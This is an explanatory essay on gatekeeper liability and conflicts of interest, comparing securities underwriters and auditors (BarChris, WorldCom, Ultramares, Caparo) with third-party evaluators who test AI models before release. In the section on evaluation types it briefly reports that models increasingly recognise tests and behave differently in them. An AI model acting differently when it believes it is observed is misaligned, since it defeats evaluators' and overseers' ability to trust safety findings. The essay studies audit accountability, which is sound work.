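# Gatekeeper liability and conflicts of interest in third-party audits of AI models before release

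## What gatekeepers do, and what a pre-release audit of an AI model is

A gatekeeper is a third party that vouches for a firm's claims, or whose cooperation the firm needs. Gatekeeper liability is the third party's legal responsibility when those claims prove false. Accountants who audit a company's books can incur it, as can banks that bring new shares to market. Outside organisations now test some of the most capable AI models before release, and their results often appear beside the developer's safety statements. It is an open question whether these organisations should have duties like an accountant's, and how much their findings are worth when the developer pays or chooses them.

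A third party is needed because the seller knows more than the buyer. A company selling shares knows the state of its order book, while buyers know only what the company tells them. The company could vouch for its figures, but a dishonest company would do the same, and buyers who cannot tell the two apart will pay less to both or not buy at all. An outsider who has inspected the books, and who would lose something by lying about them, can credibly tell buyers whether the figures are accurate. Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman developed this argument for financial markets in a 1984 article. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) quotes them as saying that the investment banker has a role "whenever verification is costly."

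Two years later, Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on "private parties who are able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers." If a share sale needs an auditor's signature, the auditor can stop a fraudulent sale by refusing to sign, even though it did not plan the fraud and gains little from it.

Scholars have since applied the word "gatekeeper" to auditors, investment banks, securities lawyers, credit rating agencies and even independent company directors, but have never agreed on who qualifies (Langenbucher, 2026, *AI Gatekeepers*). *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (Coffee, 2019) distinguishes two meanings. In the narrow one, a gatekeeper is anyone with a veto. In the broad one, it is a repeat player that certifies or verifies information for investors, vouching for someone with a greater incentive to deceive than its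 own. An organisation can vouch without having a veto, and this is roughly the position of AI evaluators today.

### Reputation, and when it fails

Reputation should keep a gatekeeper honest, and liability should help where reputation is too weak. Pritchard, in *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability*, counts regulation as a third force and argues that the threat of enormous damages may undermine both reputation and regulation. The reputation argument depends on the gatekeeper vouching for clients repeatedly. An accounting firm serves many clients over decades, and each time it vouches for one, it risks the reputation it built with the others.

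Judge Frank Easterbrook of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit gave a well-known version of the argument in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990). Investors in Continental Illinois, a bank that taxpayers rescued in the 1980s, had sued its accountant, alleging that the firm knew the bank would never recover a substantial amount of what borrowers owed it. Easterbrook found nothing concrete in the complaint to support this. He also doubted that the firm had a motive, because an accountant depends on its reputation for honesty and would be irrational to join a client's fraud. The fees for two years' audits, he wrote, "could not approach the losses" the firm would suffer if people thought it would cover up a client's fraud (quoted in Go Syfert's case-law index entry *Khan v. Jenkins*, 1990).

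Partnoy argues that whether reputation keeps a gatekeeper honest depends on what it gains and loses by lying. In his example, a gatekeeper earns $5 by certifying that securities are worth $50 when they are worth $25. If buyers find out, they will trust it less in future. A rational firm therefore lies whenever the $5 exceeds the present value of the fees it expects to lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that exposure would cost $30 in later fees but has only a one-in-ten chance of happening. The expected loss is $3, so lying is profitable. High interest rates make it more profitable because they reduce the present value of fees lost years from now. Partnoy also finds it odd that scholars who doubt that reputation will keep a company truthful readily assume that it will keep the company's auditor truthful.

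A gatekeeper's incentive to be careful depends largely on the chance that careless work will be exposed. Partnoy points out that share buyers can seldom verify afterwards what they bought, because their only measure is the price, which moves for many reasons, including chance. He adds that where most companies are honest, certified and uncertified ones perform about equally well, so a lazy gatekeeper looks as good as a careful one.

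Easterbrook's comparison assumes that one client's fees are small relative to everything else the firm could lose, so it is weaker when one client supplies a large share of the firm's income. The audit fee alone may be small, but the total may not be once the same client also buys consulting. Coffee describes firms that treat the audit as a loss leader to win more lucrative work. Even if the assumption holds for the firm, it may not hold for its employees. An employee on an annual bonus can gain this year from pleasing a client and leave before a scandal breaks.

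Some firms have little reputation to lose, such as those about to leave the market. Coffee suggests that a firm already disgraced by earlier scandals may also survive by deferring to its clients' managers. McLennan and Park's model has a stable outcome in which reputable auditors refuse bribes and charge more, while disreputable ones accept bribes because even persistent refusal would not earn them a good reputation. There is some evidence that clients sort among auditors in this way. In *Auditors are Known by the Companies They Keep*, Cook, Johnstone and colleagues used 1.2 million employment records from US broker-dealers and found that clients of the same auditor had very similar records of misconduct by their financial advisers. An auditor's history of accepting clients with much misconduct also predicted later misconduct by its clients. This does not prove that those auditors did bad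 audits, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that all auditors protect their reputations equally.

It is harder to say how often reputation fails in practice. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* treats the collapse of Enron, an American energy company, as the model case of gatekeeper failure, but one case cannot give a rate. His later paper cites a 2017 report by an international body of audit regulators, whose members found deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits they inspected, down from 47 percent in a comparable 2014 study. An audit can be deficient without the accounts being false, so the figure is better evidence of carelessness than of fraud.

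### The vocabulary of liability

A gatekeeper that issues a false certificate may also have to pay damages, and courts use a handful of terms to decide when it does. One invented company can illustrate them all. It sells shares, and its prospectus (the document that describes the offer) states that it runs forty shops when it runs twenty-five. That is a misstatement, a false statement of fact. Leaving something out can also mislead. If the company did run forty shops but its landlord had given it notice to leave thirty of them, stating only the number of shops would be misleading.

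A misstatement is material if a reasonable person relying on the document would have taken it into account. For example, fifteen missing shops would matter to anyone buying into a chain, but a wrong postcode for one shop would be immaterial.

Suppose that the company's accountant confirmed the figure of forty. The accountant was negligent, meaning that it took less than reasonable care, if it never asked for the leases and they would have shown that the figure was false. Under strict liability, the accountant pays however careful it was, even if it visited all forty addresses and the company had rented fifteen shopfronts for the day to fool it. Scienter means intent to deceive, as when the accountant knew that fifteen shops did not exist and signed anyway. Most US courts also accept recklessness as scienter, and Journal of Accountancy's *Securities Law Liability* (1998) gives the example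 of an audit so poor that it amounted to no audit.

Much depends on which of these a plaintiff has to prove. Rule 10b-5 is a central US rule against securities fraud. According to the Fifth Circuit (1994), another federal appeals court, it requires a misstatement of a material fact, made with scienter, that the plaintiff relied on and that caused the injury. The DiLeos did not come close to meeting these requirements. They essentially complained that the bank should have set aside more money against bad loans, and sooner. Easterbrook replied that a dispute over the timing of write-offs is not fraud and may not even be negligence. By contrast, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, under which investors sue underwriters, does not require proof of scienter.

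### What a pre-release audit is

AI developers also make claims that outsiders cannot check. A developer may state that its model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon, that it refuses dangerous requests, or that thieves could not easily copy it. Many of these claims appear in the system card, a report that developers often publish with a new model. Developers keep the evidence for them in their own files and computers.

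In a pre-release audit, an outside organisation checks these claims before the model is released, using information the public does not have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what such an audit might involve, though several of its many authors work for organisations that would do the auditing. It defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" here means models no more than a year behind the best. This definition is broader than a pre-release audit. It includes models that a company uses only internally, and the auditing continues after release, because a change to the model or to the software around it can make a sound conclusion misleading within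 days or weeks.

The auditor would have access to the model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company divides its computing power and makes safety decisions, and interviews with staff. The most sensitive material might go only to a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The report would state its scope, its conclusions and reasoning, and how much confidence they deserve. Directors, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

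Brundage and colleagues grade the confidence an audit can provide on four levels. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the second, the auditor has more access, relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organisation. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. Most outside assessments have less access than even the first level requires, and work from public information and publicly available products.

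The public radio story *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (WFAE, 2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard under which twenty or more are often necessary.

### Three different jobs

"Evaluation" covers several kinds of work, which would expose an evaluator to different degrees of liability. In a capability test, the evaluator gives the model questions or scenarios and analyses its responses to learn, for instance, whether it can break into a computer system. The result is the evaluator's own finding about one model under certain conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, told WFAE's reporters that it is very hard to make such results informative outside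 the test's specific settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. An evaluator that accurately reports such a test, including its limits, vouches only for what the test found.

In an audit of claims, the auditor checks whether the evidence supports a statement the developer has made. If the developer claims that a model's safeguards block nearly all requests for help with a cyberattack, the auditor would want to see the safeguards, the developer's records of attempts that got through, and proof that the version under test is the one customers will use. The auditor might also run capability tests, but its conclusion is about the developer's claim, just as an accountant's opinion is about a company's accounts. If the auditor endorses a false claim, it has helped people to believe it.

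An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September 2026. The term "embedded" does not specify the evaluator's work, which could include running tests, auditing claims or following safety decisions over months.

### Who the evaluators are

Non-profits such as SecureBio and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) do much of the best-known work. Small commercial firms have also entered the market, and Langenbucher notes that they often specialise in one technical question or one law. Large accounting and consulting firms, such as Accenture and PwC, already have reputations from other work. PwC has reportedly gone furthest among the big accounting firms in offering AI audits. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, also test models,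 but they fall outside Kraakman's definition, which covers only private parties.

Reputation has different weaknesses as a check on each kind of auditor. Very few companies build frontier models, so a specialist evaluator that loses one of them as a client may lose much of its work. A non-profit that charges nothing still needs developers to give it access to their models. A big accounting firm could survive losing any one developer and has more reputation to protect, but little of that reputation rests on AI, and the firm has other services to sell to developers.

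Outside evaluators do not yet have much power to stop the release of an AI model, because the developer can release it without their approval. WFAE reported in autumn 2026 that no law required outside evaluation of these models, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends it for large developers. Executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had just signed a voluntary White House pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The table compares the parties to a share offering with their nearest counterparts in an AI release.

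| In a share offering | In an AI release | Where the comparison is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer: the company that sells its shares | Developer | Accounting rules govern what an issuer reports and how. Safety claims have no common standard. |
| Underwriter: the bank that sells the shares to investors | AI evaluator (a weak match) | An underwriter earns its fee from the sale and can hold it up by walking away. An evaluator sells nothing to the public, and the developer can release without it. |
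| Accountant: the firm that audits the issuer's accounts | AI evaluator, when it audits claims (the closest match) | An accountant applies established rules. An evaluator often has to design its own test, and a bare capability test vouches for no claim of the developer's. |
| Investor: the buyer of the shares | Customer | An investor loses money, which a share price helps to measure. A customer may suffer other kinds of harm and may never have seen the evaluator's report. |
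| No counterpart | Public | People who bought nothing and relied on no statement can still suffer, for example when a criminal misuses the model. |

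## How underwriters investigate an offering and pay for its misstatements

When a company sells new securities to the American public, the banks that handle the sale, called underwriters, can be held liable for the company's claims as well as their own. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers recover from an underwriter if the offering document was false, unless the underwriter proves it investigated with reasonable care. The section covers only offerings registered with the government. Other rules govern an auditor's liability for an ordinary annual report.

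### What a buyer has to prove

The offering document is the registration statement, which includes the prospectus. The company files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. Section 6 of the Act (in McGraw Hill's *Selected Sections of Securities Act of 1933*) requires the company, its top executive, its finance and accounting chiefs and a majority of its directors to sign the statement. Under Section 11, courts judge whether it was true when it became "effective".

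Section 11 lists the people a buyer can sue over a false registration statement. They include everyone who signed it, every director, every underwriter, and any expert who agreed to be named as having prepared or certified part of it. Accountants, engineers and appraisers count as experts, as does anyone "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him", which might one day include an AI evaluator quoted in a prospectus. Underwriters can be liable for misstatements anywhere in the document, not just in one part as experts are.

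Anyone who bought the securities can sue, unless the defendant proves that the buyer knew of the falsehood. The buyer has to show little more than that the registration statement contained a material misstatement. Unlike under Rule 10b-5, even an honest mistake is enough, and the buyer usually need not have relied on the document. But once the company has published earnings covering at least twelve months after the effective date, new buyers must show reliance, though they can do so without having read the statement.

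Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the misstatement, or when a diligent person would have, and no more than three years after the company first offered the securities to the public.

### Why the company has no defence and the underwriter does

The due diligence defence is open to every defendant "other than the issuer", so the company is liable for a materially false prospectus however careful it was. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the company has few defences beyond showing that the buyer knew the truth. Section 11 does not explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that the company holds the facts in its own files and received the buyers' money. An underwriter is an outsider that has to find the facts. If it were liable however carefully it investigated, its liability would depend less on the quality of its investigation.

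The underwriter carries the burden of proof, so a bank that kept no record of its investigation will struggle to defend itself. An underwriter can also avoid liability if, before the effective date, it resigns and tells both the SEC and the company in writing that it will not be responsible for the statement. This is the withheld cooperation that Kraakman had in mind, with the added requirement of written notice.

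What an underwriter must prove depends on who vouched for the false passage. In the invented example of the chain of shops, the prospectus might describe forty shops in the company's own words and also contain a year's accounts audited by an accounting firm. The description is an ordinary part of the prospectus. To escape liability for it, the underwriter must show that it made a reasonable investigation and then believed the description on reasonable grounds.

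Because an expert certifies the accounts, the underwriter needs to show only that it did not believe the figures were false and had no reasonable ground to believe so. It need not have investigated them. The accountant, however, must prove that it reasonably investigated the figures it certified. Lawyers call the underwriter's easier test the reliance defence. A red flag defeats this defence because it gives the underwriter good reason to doubt the accounts.

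Under Section 11, an investigation is reasonable if it meets the standard of "a prudent man in the management of his own property", which gives a banker little help in planning one. SEC Rule 176, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), lists eight circumstances for a court to consider. They include the type of company and security, whether the person reasonably relied on officers or employees who should have known the facts, and, for an underwriter, its role in the offering and how much information about the company was available. The rule does not rank these circumstances, prescribe a procedure, or guarantee that any particular set of checks will be enough.

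### The investigation in order

Bankers and their lawyers usually start by interviewing executives. They go through a draft of the prospectus and ask where each claim comes from, what might go wrong and what the company will do with the money it raises. They may also call customers, lenders and the auditors. The interviews help them decide what to look for, but the people answering want the sale to go ahead.

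The lawyers then review documents, comparing the answers with minutes of board and committee meetings, large contracts, loan agreements and correspondence about disputes. If an executive has described $10 million of firm orders, somebody should read the contracts and add up the orders.

The underwriters then ask the accountants for a comfort letter. An audit covers the accounts up to a fixed date, often months before the sale, and the letter covers changes in the figures since then. It requires much less work than an audit. One accounting firm's written programme for a 1961 offering required its staff to read minutes, compare the latest interim accounts with the previous year's, and ask about bad debts, new liabilities and changes to important contracts. In the letter, the accountants typically list their procedures and say that they found nothing to suggest a material problem. The letter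 is private to the underwriters and is usually not part of the prospectus.

Lawyers provide a similar letter, called a negative assurance letter, about the rest of the prospectus. They state that, after taking part in its preparation, they have no reason to believe it contains a material misstatement, normally excluding the financial figures. This is deliberately weaker than stating that the prospectus is true, and the letter's reliability depends on the work the lawyers did.

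The last step is to repeat these checks, because an answer that was true in March is no defence if it was false on the effective date in May. In this "bring-down" check, the bankers ask management whether anything has changed, the accountants update their comfort letter, and the lawyers look again for new lawsuits or defaults. Underwriters usually do this just before the sale becomes binding and again at the closing, when money and securities change hands.

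### BarChris: good questions and no checks

BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, increased its sales from about $800,000 in 1956 to about $8.5 million in 1960, though its prospectus gave the 1960 figure as almost $9.2 million. In May 1961 it sold debentures, a kind of bond, to pay for further growth, and by October 1962 it was in bankruptcy proceedings. More than sixty buyers of the debentures sued. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.*, Judge McLean (1968) found almost no earlier decisions on what the due diligence defence required.

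The company was always short of cash because customers paid in instalments over several years. It raised money by selling their promissory notes to a finance company, Talcott, which could make BarChris buy the notes back if customers defaulted. By spring 1961 several customers had fallen badly behind. According to the prospectus, BarChris had been required to buy back less than half of one percent of such notes since 1955. McLean found this literally true but misleading, since Talcott had held off on formal buyback demands partly because it knew BarChris was about to receive over $3 million from the debentures.

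Eight banks led by Drexel underwrote the issue. Drexel's partner Coleman read the reports of BarChris's two big competitors and asked BarChris's banks and Talcott about the company. In March he and Ballard, the underwriters' lawyer, held three long meetings with the company's representatives. They asked sensible questions, and Kircher, BarChris's treasurer, gave reassuring answers, but nobody compared those answers with the records.

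| What the underwriters asked about | What they heard | What the records or a later check would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled orders | The figure would be "hard and fast" | Firm orders of $2,415,000, against $6,905,000 in the prospectus |
| Customers' leases that BarChris had guaranteed | It was liable for 25 percent | It was liable for 100 percent on one type of lease |
| Operating alleys itself | It operated none | It had run one since December 1960 |
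| Building alleys without a customer's contract | It built none | Days earlier, its executive committee had heard of twelve, under way or about to start |
| Loans from the company's officers | The old loans were repaid, and no more were planned | New loans followed in April, and $386,615 was outstanding when the statement became effective |

For the document review, Ballard sent a junior lawyer on a one-day visit. The lawyer had qualified three months earlier and had never worked on a registration statement. He read the directors' minutes, and the only "major contract" he could later remember seeing was an insurance policy. Kircher told the lawyers that the missing executive committee minutes covered only routine matters. Kircher's own notes of those meetings recorded long discussions of customers in default, but Ballard did not ask for them. A week before the effective date, Ballard raised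 the defaults again, accepted another reassurance, and did no further checking. His firm wrote to the underwriters that it had no reason to believe the prospectus was false, and that it had not verified what the company had told it.

McLean rejected the underwriters' argument that they could trust the company's officers, as directors may under New York law. He reasoned that directors put officers in a position of trust, but underwriters do not choose them, and that officers have an interest in making the business sound better than it is. If underwriters could escape liability by repeating what management told them, the right to sue them would give investors no extra protection. He therefore required "some reasonable attempt to verify the data" and found that the underwriters' counsel had made almost none.

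He expected a check of things that were easy to check, not an audit. It is hard to call that onerous when reading the contracts would have exposed a $4.49 million error. He left the harder question of how far verification must go in other cases to the facts of each.

The other banks had done nothing themselves and relied on Drexel, so they lost the defence too. McLean did not decide whether a good investigation by Drexel would have protected them. All the underwriters kept the reliance defence for the audited 1960 figures. Some defendants argued that this defence covered the entire document, because the lawyers were also experts and were responsible for all of it. McLean rejected this, holding that the only expert was the accounting firm Peat, Marwick, and only for the accounts it had certified.

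Peat, Marwick fared worse. The man who did most of its audit was about thirty, was not yet a certified accountant, and had never been in charge of such a job before. He missed that "Heavenly Lanes", which BarChris had recorded as sold, was the same alley as "Capitol Lanes", which BarChris still controlled. He then spent 20½ hours reviewing events since the audit and found none of the problems of 1961. McLean judged him by the accounting profession's standards. He found that the firm's written programme met them, but that its employee had skipped some steps and was "too easily satisfied with glib answers".

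However, McLean did not blame the accountant for missing one of the errors. BarChris had made its year-end cash balance look better with $145,000 that it had to give back in January. The accountant had properly confirmed the balance with the bank and had no reason to suspect the arrangement.

### WorldCom: when an audit is not enough

The BarChris underwriters could safely rely on the audited figures in the prospectus, but the WorldCom case cast doubt on whether underwriters could always do so. WorldCom, a telephone company audited by Arthur Andersen, sold $5 billion of bonds in 2000 and almost $12 billion in 2001. By early 2001 at the latest, its executives were secretly falsifying its accounts by moving "line costs" from expenses into capital accounts, according to CaseBriefsCo's *In Re Worldcom, Inc. Securities Litigation*. Line costs were what WorldCom paid other companies to carry its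 calls.

A hypothetical example shows why a company would do this. If it pays $100 million this year to use other firms' lines and records the payment as an expense, its profit falls by $100 million. If it records the payment as an asset and writes it off over ten years, this year's profit falls by only $10 million. The company then looks far better at controlling its costs, even though it has no extra cash.

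WorldCom announced a huge correction on June 25, 2002, and investors sued the underwriters. The banks invoked both defences. According to the law firm Proskauer (2005), these depended on whether the banks could rely on Andersen's audit work and on its comfort letter about the first quarter of 2001. The investors replied that the banks had done almost no investigation of their own and had ignored red flags. In LSD.Law's summary of the arguments, these included the decline of WorldCom's MCI business and the company's ratio of line costs to revenue (its "E/R ratio"), which was noticeably better than its main competitors' even though they were in much the same business.

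The banks' position had some merit. The ratio was public, a large accounting firm had approved the accounts, and a company can have low costs because it is well run. The banks also argued that the executives had hidden the fraud so well that no amount of diligence would have found it. Section 11 gives little support to that last argument for the ordinary parts of a registration statement, because the defence requires a belief formed "after reasonable investigation". A bank that never investigated cannot meet that condition by showing that an investigation would have missed the fraud.

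Judge Denise Cote of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled in *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004) that an underwriter may rely on audited accounts, but not blindly, and must look further when there is a red flag. She thought a jury could reasonably see the gap between WorldCom's ratio and its competitors' as a red flag. She also considered whether the value of WorldCom's assets and the personal finances of its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, were red flags in the 2001 offering.

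Andersen's comfort letters gave the banks less protection than its audits did. Cote held that a comfort letter does not turn unaudited quarterly figures into an expert's part of the registration statement. The banks therefore had to prove that they had reasonably investigated those figures, and a comfort letter could be evidence of this but was not enough by itself. This matters because the newest figures in a prospectus, which an investor may care about most, are often unaudited.

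She was ruling on the banks' request to win without a trial, which she largely refused. She did not find that they had been careless, and no jury decided the question because they settled. Citigroup had agreed to pay about $2.6 billion in May 2004, before the ruling. JPMorgan agreed to pay $2 billion in March 2005, and settlements with all defendants came to roughly $6.1 billion. That total covers more than poor due diligence on bonds, because the class also included people who had bought WorldCom's shares since April 1999, according to *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, by the investors' lead law firm, BLB&G.

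WorldCom used shelf registration, which made the banks' position harder because sales can happen quickly. A company registers securities in advance and sells them when the market looks good. Much of the registration statement then consists of references to reports the company filed earlier, and a bank may have only days to check documents it did not help write. Rule 176 lets a court consider whether an underwriter had any responsibility for such a document when the company first filed it, but this is only one of eight circumstances the rule lists. A bank that agrees to a quick sale is still responsible for what the old reports contain.

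### What the underwriter pays

Suppose a company sells 1,000,000 shares to the public at $20 each. Its prospectus contains a material misstatement, the truth comes out, and the shares are worth $12 when the buyers sue, a loss of $8 a share. The defendants prove that $3 of the fall had other causes, such as an industry-wide slump. That leaves damages of $5 a share, or $5 million if all the original buyers still hold their shares and sue.

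The defendants have to prove that the slump caused $3 of the $8 loss. If they cannot separate its effect from that of the misstatement, they owe the full $8 a share, or $8 million. The defendants in BarChris argued that the decline of bowling had caused all of every buyer's loss. McLean did not accept this, because the buyers had bought and sold at very different times, one of them after the company entered bankruptcy proceedings. He put off the question until he could look at each buyer separately.

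Section 11 adjusts the sum for what the buyer paid and when the buyer sold. Someone who bought later on the market at $26 still counts only $20 as the starting price. Someone who sold at $14 before suing has lost $6, before any deduction for other causes. If the price recovers and a buyer sells at $15 during the lawsuit, the loss shrinks to $5, but a buyer who sells at $9 during the lawsuit cannot claim the further drop.

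An underwriter that took 100,000 of the shares also cannot owe more than the total price at which it offered them to the public, here $2 million. It loses this cap if it knowingly accepted a benefit from the company that other underwriters in the same position did not share proportionately. Up to the cap, its liability is joint and several, so buyers can collect from it without first pursuing the company or working out its own share of the fault, and they will do so if the company is bankrupt.

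Even with the cap, the underwriter could lose far more than it earned. If it made $1.40 a share, it earned $140,000 on the shares for which it could lose $2 million. The accountant's liability, by contrast, is limited only by the price at which the company offered the shares. If the misstatement was in the accounts it certified, the accountant could owe the whole $5 million, whatever its fee.

### Why the company cannot simply pay the bank back

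Underwriting agreements commonly contain an indemnity, a promise by the company to reimburse the underwriter for what it has to pay. In the example, the bank would pay the buyers $2 million and then recover that amount from the company. The bank seeks this protection from the company because it cannot have the buyers give up their rights. The U.S. Code makes any such term void.

Courts have resisted letting the company indemnify the bank because this removes the reason for making the bank liable. If the company will pay in the end, the bank loses little by skipping the investigation. In *Globus v. Law Research Service* (1969), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an indemnity for an underwriter that had actually known of the misstatement, and later courts extended the refusal to underwriters that had merely been negligent. The SEC has long held that it is against public policy for a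 company to indemnify its directors, officers and controlling persons against liability under the Act. The payment is also partly circular, because it comes from the company, and the defrauded buyers who kept their shares own part of the company.

The argument for indemnity is that the company usually knew more and behaved worse than the bank, so it seems unfair to make the bank pay. Section 11 addresses this by allowing contribution, which lets a defendant that has paid recover a share from others who were also liable. A defendant guilty of fraudulent misrepresentation cannot claim contribution from one who was not. If a court divided the bank's $2 million equally between the bank and the company, the bank would recover $1 million and still lose $1 million. Indemnity and contribution are both worth little against a company with no money, and both BarChris and WorldCom were bankrupt by the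 time their underwriters had to defend themselves.

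## When auditors and certifiers answer to people who did not hire them

Section 11 lets buyers in a registered offering sue an accountant they did not hire. Outside such offerings, case law mostly determines who may sue over a careless audit or inspection. The client can sue under its contract, but anyone else must usually show that the auditor owed them a duty of care. Courts find such a duty much more readily for physical injury than for purely financial loss.

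### Ultramares and the thirty-two copies

The leading case on financial loss is the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth about $1.07 million. Stern was insolvent. One of its employees had entered $706,843 of invented sales in the ledger, and a junior accountant included them in the total, thinking they would be checked later, but no one checked them. The seventeen invoices behind the entry had no shipping or customer order numbers. The auditors also discovered that Stern had pledged the same customers' debts to as many as four banks at once, but accepted an employee's explanation.

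The accounting firm Touche, Niven knew that its client Stern borrowed heavily and would show the audit certificate to lenders, so it supplied thirty-two numbered copies without knowing who would receive them. One went to Ultramares, a finance company that had refused to lend to Stern without certified accounts. Stern went bankrupt within a year, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for the auditors' negligence.

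Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo agreed that a jury could find the audit careless, but he set the award aside because the auditors owed Ultramares no duty of care. If they did, he wrote, a mere slip might expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." An auditor cannot tell how much strangers relying on a certificate will lend, how long it will circulate, or how many people will read it.

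Cardozo had to distinguish an earlier decision of his own court, *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922). A seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify a shipment and give the buyer a copy. The certified weight was wrong, the buyer overpaid, and the court held the weighers liable. The buyer's use of the certificate was the "end and aim of the transaction", whereas Stern had ordered its audit mainly for its own use. The weighers also knew who would rely on their figure and for what purchase.

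The decision protected auditors from liability to lenders for honest blunders, but not for fraud. The auditors owed every lender a duty to certify honestly, which included not claiming knowledge they lacked. EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* explains that Cardozo also said extreme negligence can be equivalent to fraud, even without an intent to deceive. The court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim.

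New York restated its rule in *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985). A lender with no contract with the accountant must show that the accountant knew of a particular purpose for the report, knew a particular party would rely on it for that purpose, and did something linking itself to that party. The court dismissed the claim against Andersen because the complaint alleged only that the firm knew or should have known of the lender's reliance. In a second lawsuit decided at the same time, it let a lender sue a different accounting firm because the lender had regularly discussed the audits with the accountants. Courts elsewhere still take the warning in *Ultramares* seriously, and California's highest court quoted it in 2019 and 2022.

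### Section 552 and the Osborne computer

Most American courts that have considered the question have adopted a rule between New York's and liability to everyone. They usually rely on section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it.

Under section 552, someone who carelessly supplies false information for use in business can be liable for the resulting financial loss, within two limits. The person who relied on the information must belong to a limited group that the supplier meant to guide, or knew the client meant to guide. The loss must also come from the transaction the supplier had in mind, or one substantially like it. An auditor who knows that a client will use the report to borrow $50,000 can be liable to the lender, even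 without knowing the lender's name. An auditor who performs a routine annual audit without being told how the report will be used generally cannot, even though everyone knows that such reports circulate.

The California Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), a suit by investors in Osborne Computer, a maker of portable computers. Arthur Young had approved Osborne's 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000. The investors' expert put the true result at a loss of more than $3 million. One of the firm's senior auditors had found $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended a letter to Osborne's board about its weak accounting controls. His superiors did not follow his recommendation. A month later the firm issued a clean opinion, and the partner in charge personally delivered a hundred copies.

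Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983. A jury rejected the investors' claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but found Arthur Young professionally negligent and awarded about $4.3 million. The Supreme Court reversed the award 5–2. It held that only the client can sue an auditor for professional negligence. People within section 552's limited group can sue for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that the auditor had no reasonable ground to believe. Anyone whose reliance was reasonably foreseeable can sue for intentional fraud.

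The majority gave three reasons. First, the auditor has a secondary role, since the client writes the accounts, pays for the audit and decides who sees the report, but after the client goes bankrupt the auditor may be the only party left with money to sue for. Second, investors can protect themselves, such as by commissioning their own audit. Third, the judges doubted that wider liability would make audits much better, and thought auditors might instead avoid young companies, which often fail.

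The self-protection argument suits these plaintiffs, who included venture capital funds and a director of the company, better than it would suit someone with a few thousand dollars of savings. The court also accepted that a clean report is often an "admission ticket" to venture capital, so its rule denies a claim to many of the people these reports help persuade.

Some states went further than section 552. In *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), New Jersey's highest court allowed claims by anyone the auditor should reasonably have expected to receive the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. It reasoned that auditors could insure themselves and that liability would make them more careful. The California Supreme Court replied that nobody had produced data showing that liability would improve audits, though its own fear that auditors would withdraw rested largely on commentators'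 reasoning. New Jersey's legislature replaced the *Rosenblum* rule with a much narrower one in 1995.

### Caparo and the purpose of an audit

English courts reach a similar result by asking what the audit was for. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (House of Lords, 1990), Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical equipment maker, and then taken over the company. Caparo alleged that it had relied on accounts audited by Touche Ross, and that these showed a profit of about £1.3 million when they should have shown a loss of over £400,000. The judges had to decide only whether the auditors would have owed Caparo a duty if these allegations were true.

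The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, either as an outside investor or as a shareholder buying more shares. Parliament required the audit so that shareholders could supervise the company together at its general meeting, but Caparo had used the report to decide what to buy. Lord Bridge said that a claimant must normally show that the auditor knew the statement would reach the claimant, individually or as one of an identifiable class, in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that the auditor knew the claimant was very likely to rely on it for that transaction.

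*Caparo* is also known for three general conditions for a duty of care: the harm must be foreseeable, the parties must have a sufficiently close relationship ("proximity"), and imposing a duty must be fair, just and reasonable. Lord Bridge considered the last two little more than convenient labels and preferred to extend the law step by step from decided cases.

In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a building society hired a surveyor to value a house before it lent money to the buyer. The buyer paid the surveyor's fee and relied on the report, but the house had serious defects. The House of Lords held the surveyor liable and struck down the surveyor's disclaimer under a statute on unfair contract terms. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), by contrast, a disclaimer protected a bank that had given a favourable credit reference for a customer. A disclaimer can therefore defeat a claim that would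 otherwise succeed, but English courts will not always enforce it against an ordinary house buyer.

### One careless audit under four rules

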